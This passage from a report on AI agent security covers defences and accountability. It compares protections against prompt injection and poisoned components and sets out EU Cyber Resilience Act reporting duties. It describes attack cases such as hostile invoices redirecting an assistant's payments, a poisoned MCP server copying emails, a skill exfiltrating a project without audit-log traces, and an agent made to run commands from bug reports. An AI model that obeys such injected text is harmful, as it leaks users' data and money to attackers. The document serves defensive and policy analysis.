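Monitoring has a similar difficulty. In February 2026, the security company Mitiga published a skill that sent a developer's entire project to an outside server, and the audit log was empty afterwards. Li and colleagues argue that a monitor needs a statement of which files and addresses a skill should use to recognise misuse. Protecting instruction files is easier. A host can make files such as OpenClaw's HEARTBEAT.md read-only, or alert the user when their fingerprints change. This prevents an attack from lasting into later sessions, whether it began with a web page or a plugin.

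Asking a person to approve irreversible actions can stop both kinds of attack, but whether it does depends on what the person sees and when. Cursor's approval dialog left out the stolen key in the adding-tool attack, and even a complete dialog would not have revealed postmark-mcp's extra recipient.

Approval works best as close as possible to the final effect. If the bookkeeper confirms each payment on the bank's own page, that page shows the account that will receive the money. An attacker's account number will therefore appear there whether it came from a hostile invoice, a poisoned tool description or the plugin's code. The check only works if the bookkeeper compares the number with the supplier's known account. People who approve many requests a day stop reading them, so a firm should save this step for actions it cannot undo.

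### Matching the defence to the classification

The table compares defences for the three classifications that involve an attack on a component or a model. In attacks classified as "both", the hostile part is text in an installed component.

| Defence | Component compromise | Prompt injection | Both | Main gap or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before installation | Finds hostile code already present | No effect | Finds hostile text already present | Later changes and outside pages |
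| Pinning, with a check that the pin holds | Blocks later changes | No effect | Blocks later changes | Delays security fixes; cannot cover remote servers |
| Signatures and provenance | Block impostors and tampering after release | No effect | Block impostors and tampering after release | A malicious publisher can sign too |
| Static scanning | Finds some hostile code | No effect | Weak against prose | Many false alarms |
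| Revocation | Stops new installations | No effect | Stops new installations | Existing copies remain |
| Model training and filters | No effect | Lower the success rate | Weak, especially for skills | Persistent attackers still succeed |
| Separating the plan from the data | No effect | Blocks most attacks | Weak if the planning model trusts the text | Can greatly reduce usefulness |
| Breaking up the three-part combination | Little effect | Prevents data theft | Prevents theft through the model's actions | Does not protect payments or records |
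| Least privilege and sandboxing | Limit damage | Limit damage | Limit damage | Some tasks need broad access |
| Approval at the point of effect | Can stop the action | Can stop the action | Can stop the action | People stop reading the requests |

When neither label applies, the defence is ordinary security work, such as replacing a stolen password or fixing a bug. An attack with several stages may need a different defence at each stage. Cline could have stopped the attack by not letting Claude run commands while reading strangers' bug reports, or by keeping the release job's cache separate. Cline's users had no control over either, but they could have stayed on the previous version by pinning it.

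Using a prompt filter against a poisoned component is a serious mistake. A filter in front of postmark-mcp would have processed an ordinary request and an ordinary confirmation while the tool kept copying emails. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses an extension that gave an attacker a lasting way to log in to the victim's computer. That connection does not pass through a model, so a prompt filter would never examine it.

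The firm has to remove the compromised component, check what it left behind and replace any credentials it could have read, even if the poisoned part is text that a filter might catch. If the firm only filtered the text, the attacker would still control the component and could add code that commits the same theft in the next update.

The other mistake is to use package signing against hostile content. Every component in EchoLeak and the GitHub exploit was genuine, so signature checks would have passed in both attacks. Yang and colleagues likewise point out that an agent under an attacker's influence will use a verified tool to do the harm. If a firm responds to a fraudulent invoice by verifying its accounting plugin, its agent will still use that plugin to pay the next one. Requiring signed emails would help only a little, because criminals can take over a real supplier's mailbox, and a firm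 has to read messages from suppliers it has never dealt with.

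## Who has to fix, report and answer for the attack

Classifying an attack helps show who can remove its cause, but it doesn't settle who has a legal duty to report it or who deserves blame. If malicious instructions in an invoice make a firm's mail assistant redirect a payment, the assistant's vendor may be the only one who can fix the vulnerability, although the firm gave the assistant more access than it needed. Most of the blame belongs to the criminal who wrote the invoice.

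Six parties may be involved: the model's developer, the agent's vendor, the component's publisher, the marketplace that lists the component, the deployer and the user. One company can have several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, develops the model in Claude Code, sells the agent and runs official plugin catalogues.

### Who can remove the cause

| Classification | Who can remove the cause | Who can only limit the harm | Whom to tell first |
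|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The agent vendor, for the particular path the attack took; nobody yet, for the general weakness | Model developer, deployer, user | The agent vendor |
| Component compromise, honest publisher | The publisher, with a clean release; the deployer, by removing the bad version | Marketplace, agent vendor | The publisher and everyone who installed the component |
| Component compromise, malicious publisher | The deployer, by removing the component | Marketplace, agent vendor | The marketplace and everyone who installed the component |
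| Both, through hostile text in a component | The same parties as for component compromise | Model developer, marketplace, agent vendor | The same parties as for component compromise, and the agent vendor |
| Neither: a bug in an honest component | The component's publisher | Agent vendor, deployer | The component's publisher |
| Neither: a stolen password | The account's owner | The service provider | The service provider |

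A model developer can make injections succeed less often but has no influence over code that the model never reads. The agent vendor can do more because it controls the host, which determines what enters the context window, when the user has to approve an action, and where code runs. Microsoft, for example, closed the EchoLeak attack path itself.

A single vendor can't fix every weakness in agent skills. Li and colleagues separate the weaknesses that follow from the Agent Skills standard from those that depend on the product running the skill. Isolation depends on the product, and after skills first appeared, Anthropic added modes to Claude Code that restrict access to files and the network. But the standard itself doesn't separate instructions from data or make a skill's declared permissions binding. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now oversees the standard, so it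 is in the best position to change this for every product.

A component's publisher can repair only what it publishes, and a marketplace can only withdraw a listing. The deployer can always stop the immediate harm by switching the agent off. It may also be the only party with access to both the context window and the installed files, so the others depend on it for evidence. Users can rarely fix anything, but they are often the first to notice a problem.

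### What vendors accept as a flaw

A vendor that could fix a problem may not agree that it is a flaw. In March, OpenAI (2026) set out rules for a programme that rewards outside researchers for reporting safety problems. The programme accepts some reports that do not meet OpenAI's criteria for a security vulnerability.

Injected content qualifies for OpenAI's programme if, at least half the time, an outsider's text can take over a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. Other harmful actions by an agent qualify if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. Jailbreaks don't qualify, though OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for jailbreaks that involve particular kinds of harm.

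The rules don't mention malicious components that a user has approved. A researcher who found one would have to rely on a general clause that allows OpenAI to consider flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

The 50% threshold keeps out reports that nobody can reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 30% of the time would not qualify. If an attacker sent it to ten employees and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 97%.

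OpenClaw's maintainers accept much less, since they reject reports that rely on prompt injection alone and hold users responsible for the skills they trust.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, and Anthropic fixed the Claude Code flaw that exposed secret keys, but both companies declined to treat the theft of login tokens, which requires prior access to the computer, as a vulnerability. These decisions on single reports are weaker evidence than written rules, but they suggest that a vendor is more likely to treat an attack as a vulnerability if it comes from a stranger with no access than if it uses something the user has already allowed. If that pattern holds, a malicious plugin that the user approved is the hardest of the three kinds of problem to get an agent vendor to accept as a vulnerability.

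### The dispute over MCP's local transport

In 2026, a security company and Anthropic disagreed about who should fix a weakness in how hosts start local MCP servers. With the STDIO transport, the host runs a command that starts the server, and the two programs then communicate through standard input and output.

OX Security's *Arbitrary Command Execution (RCE) on any system running a vulnerable Anthropic MCP* describes a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in this design. If an application lets outside input reach the command, an attacker can run any program on the machine and access its data and keys. Tom's Hardware reports that the flaw affects the official developer kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust, spanning more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 server instances.

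OX says it repeatedly recommended a fix to the protocol itself, which would have protected millions of users at once. According to OX, Anthropic declined to change the protocol's architecture and described the behaviour as "expected". BestHub's *Anthropic MCP Protocol's Design-Level Flaw Threatens Over 200K Servers* reports, at second hand, that Anthropic considers running commands an intentional feature and expects each application's developers to check the command, as they would check what they pass to a database or a library.

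Anthropic has a point, because the transport is meant to start programs, and the makers of a general-purpose kit cannot know which programs an application's owner wants to run. An attacker also needs some way to influence the command, so the download and server counts are only upper limits on how many machines a stranger could take over.

OX's best evidence is that many developers made the same mistake. BestHub lists LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as having fixed their versions of the problem, and six other products, including Windsurf and Cursor, as having only received reports. The comparison with databases also supports OX, because database libraries offer parameterised queries. A similarly safe default for MCP might start only programs that the deployer had listed in advance. This would make some applications harder to build and would not help if the deployer listed a malicious program.

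Application developers should therefore fix their own products now, since they don't have to wait for anyone. MCP's maintainers could still stop the mistake from recurring. Anthropic no longer decides that alone, because it donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025.

OX's headline places the flaw in "AI supply chains", but nobody had tampered with the developer kits. Even if OX is right about the flaw, the kits are vulnerable, not compromised. An attack through them includes prompt injection only if a model followed an attacker's text and inserted the hostile command. If a stranger typed the command into a web form, the attack involves neither prompt injection nor a compromised kit.

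### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) legally requires many vendors to report attacks. It applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event, even for products they sold before that date. Most of their other duties, such as handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, start on December 11, 2027.

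| | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| What has happened | A malicious actor has used a flaw in the product | An attack on the manufacturer's development, production or maintenance could put users at greater risk |
| Closest classification | Prompt injection, or exploitation of an ordinary bug | Compromise of a component through its publisher |
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
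| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* web page, the manufacturer reports once, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to the national incident response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment and, in most cases, to ENISA at the same time. The manufacturer also has to inform affected users and tell them what they can do. If it doesn't, the response team may do so instead.

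Under the Commission's guidance of July 27, 2026, "becoming aware" requires a "reasonable degree of certainty" after an initial assessment, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026), so receiving the first suspicious message is not enough. The guidance is not binding, but the authorities that enforce the act are expected to follow it. A customer's complaint or a press report can provide the knowledge that starts the reporting period, according to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, so a manufacturer cannot safely leave either unread.

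*The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Micro and small enterprises face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

Constantin also points out that the act covers products, not how someone deploys an agent. The firm in the mail-assistant example does not breach the act by letting the accounting plugin use all of the bookkeeper's access, even if that decision makes an attack much worse.

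Coverage also depends on whether the agent is a product or a service. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance includes software installed on people's own devices, such as browser extensions, but generally excludes applications used only through a web browser. An agent installed on a desktop computer is therefore usually covered, while the same company's agent on a website may not be.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a remote model can be part of an installed agent. The act counts remote processing as part of a product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the software or had it designed under its responsibility. A vendor that runs its own model for its desktop agent probably meets this test, but one that rents another company's model probably does not. A rented model seems comparable to a third party's generic storage service, which SCHUTZWERK's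 *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) treats as an outside dependency that the manufacturer has to assess.

### Is a successful prompt injection an exploited vulnerability?

The European Union's act does not mention prompt injection, but its definitions are broad. A vulnerability is a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. It counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission.

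An injection against the mail assistant seems to meet this definition. The host's failure to separate an outsider's text from its instructions is at least a susceptibility. The firm allowed the assistant to read email but didn't allow a stranger to direct it. The vendor should report the attack once it has reliable evidence that it happened.

A weakness can meet the definition even if every current language model shares it and no complete fix exists. This holds even if a vendor argues that the weakness is a limit of the technology rather than a flaw in one product. Only the final report depends on a remedy, and a mitigation such as a new limit on outgoing mail is enough to start its 14-day period.

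The vendor could also blame the firm for connecting the assistant to a public mailbox, but this would be a weak defence because the product is sold to read mail. SCHUTZWERK describes a control system whose instructions say to use it only on trusted networks, and notes that this instruction does not replace authentication. A warning to read only trusted email would be even less adequate for a mail assistant.

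It is harder to decide what counts as one vulnerability. Manufacturers report vulnerabilities, not individual attacks, so if susceptibility to injection is a single vulnerability, a vendor would report it once and could stay silent about every later attack. The vendor might not have to report it at all. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the duty does not cover vulnerabilities that the manufacturer already knew attackers were exploiting before September 11, 2026. It makes more sense to treat each specific gap, such as a filter that lets data leave through a link, as a vulnerability. Users and authorities could then learn about new gaps, and the vendor would not have to report every hostile email. Neither reading is certain until the authorities or a court address the question.

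Researchers' demonstrations do not trigger the duty to report. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explains that a manufacturer need not report a flaw found through a reward programme if there is no evidence of malicious use, though it may do so voluntarily. EchoLeak would therefore not have required a report even if Aim Security had found it this autumn. Most of the injections in MITRE's recent case studies are also exercises, so manufacturers may report few prompt injections at first.

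Under the act, an attack that usually fails becomes reportable once it succeeds against one customer and the manufacturer has reliable evidence of it. The act has no equivalent to OpenAI's 50% threshold.

### When the fault is in someone else's component

A manufacturer must report exploited flaws in any part of its product, including parts that other people wrote. If attackers used the LangChain bug against customers of a commercial agent, the agent's vendor would have to report it. The European Commission says the component's manufacturer must also report the flaw if that manufacturer has placed the component on the market.

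SCHUTZWERK reduces the vendor's assessment to three questions: whether the product contains the vulnerable code, whether an attacker can reach that code in the product, and whether someone is exploiting it there. A new CVE number for a component does not by itself start the 24-hour reporting period. From December 2027, manufacturers must also check third-party components before building them into a product and tell the maintainers about any vulnerabilities they find.

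This applies to parts that the vendor built in. If a user later adds a plugin from an outside publisher, the publisher is normally the plugin's manufacturer. The act is well suited to cases where an attacker hijacks an honest publisher's updates. Its introduction gives malicious code in a manufacturer's release channel as an example of a severe incident. Today, a manufacturer would therefore have to report an altered release like those of Cline and Amazon Q. Amazon would have to report even though a bug disabled the malicious code, because an incident can be severe if it is capable of leading to the execution of such code.

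Several common sources of agent components fall partly or wholly outside the act:

- Publishers who give away open-source software and do not make money from it are generally not supplying it commercially. An organisation that supports such software over the long term may be an "open-source software steward", with lighter duties. The Agentic AI Foundation could be one for MCP, if commercial products are meant to use the software it supports.
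- A registry or marketplace that only hosts other people's components has no reporting duty. It gets one if it also sells components under its own name.
- A skill made entirely of prose may not be software, which the act defines as "computer code". Its scripts would be.

When a hostile instruction gets into a commercial plugin's update, it matters less that the instruction is prose rather than code. Even if the instruction is not "malicious code", the incident is severe if it could weaken the plugin's ability to protect important data or functions.

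A publisher that is itself the attacker will not file a report, but anyone else may voluntarily report a malicious component. When someone other than the manufacturer reports an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, the response team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. For a package such as postmark-mcp, that could mean warning the attacker, so the person reporting it should state clearly that they suspect the publisher.

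### Liability, approval and blame

The European Union's separate directive on product liability, which the EU describes as complementary to the act, makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by a lack of safety in their products, even if they were not at fault. Failing to provide security updates can be enough to make them liable. Filing a report under the act does not by itself increase a manufacturer's liability.

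How much blame a party other than the attacker deserves depends mostly on what it knew and how easily it could have acted. Cline's maintainers left the vulnerable job running for 39 days after a private report, although removing it took 30 minutes. They are therefore more to blame than Microsoft, which fixed EchoLeak before any known attack on a customer.

A user's approval is a weak reason to blame them if they could not see what they were approving, as with the consent gap in skills. Someone who installs a GIF converter has accepted some risk but has not agreed to run ransomware. OpenClaw's maintainers argue that the user chose to trust the author. That argument is stronger when the user is an administrator who had the time and skill to inspect the files.

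The firm's administrator left automatic updates on for the accounting plugin. This allowed a bad release to be installed, but it would also have allowed security fixes, so the decision was defensible. Giving the plugin access to every file on the bookkeeper's computer is harder to defend, because recording bills does not require that access.

### One leak, two sets of duties

Suppose the mail assistant is a commercial product installed on the firm's computer, and the accounting plugin is a commercial product from another company. Both companies sell in the EU. On a Monday morning, a supplier tells the firm that a stranger has copies of its invoices.

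In one version of the case, a hostile email made the assistant send out the invoices. In the other, an attacker hijacked the plugin publisher's release system and added code that uploaded the invoices. The firm does not know which happened, so it switches off the assistant, saves the context window, the logs and the plugin's files, and tells both the assistant's vendor and the plugin's publisher. The vendor has to act if the evidence shows that the assistant followed an email, and the publisher has to act if the evidence points to the plugin's code.

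In both versions, the responsible company becomes reasonably certain of the cause at 3 p.m. on Tuesday.

| Deadline | Hostile email | Poisoned update |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 3 p.m. | The assistant's vendor sends an early warning of an exploited vulnerability | The plugin's publisher sends an early warning of a severe incident and states whether it suspects a malicious act |
| Friday, 3 p.m. | The vendor describes the product, the weakness, the attack and any protective steps | The publisher gives its first assessment of the incident and any protective steps |
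| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or mitigation | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The European Union sets no exact deadline for telling users, but the duty begins when the company learns of the attack. In the email version, the vendor should tell its customers how to limit outgoing mail until a fix is ready, and the plugin's publisher has nothing to report. In the update version, the publisher should tell customers which release is bad and tell them to replace any credentials the plugin could read. The marketplace should withdraw the release, although the act may not require it to. The assistant's vendor probably has no duty to report, because it did not build the plugin into its product.

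If the poisoned update contained an instruction for the model instead of code, the attack would be both a prompt injection and a plugin compromise. The publisher would still report a severe incident. It is less clear whether the assistant's vendor would also have to report an exploited vulnerability, because the assistant followed text from a component that the firm had told it to trust.

In either version, the act does not require the firm to report the attack, since the firm only uses the products. But invoices often contain names, addresses and bank details, so the firm may still have to report the leak under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers to align their reports under the different laws so that they do not give inconsistent accounts of the same event. The firm and the company at fault have the same reason to compare evidence before Friday,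 because if the firm reports a hacked plugin and its vendor reports a hostile email, one of them will have to correct its report.
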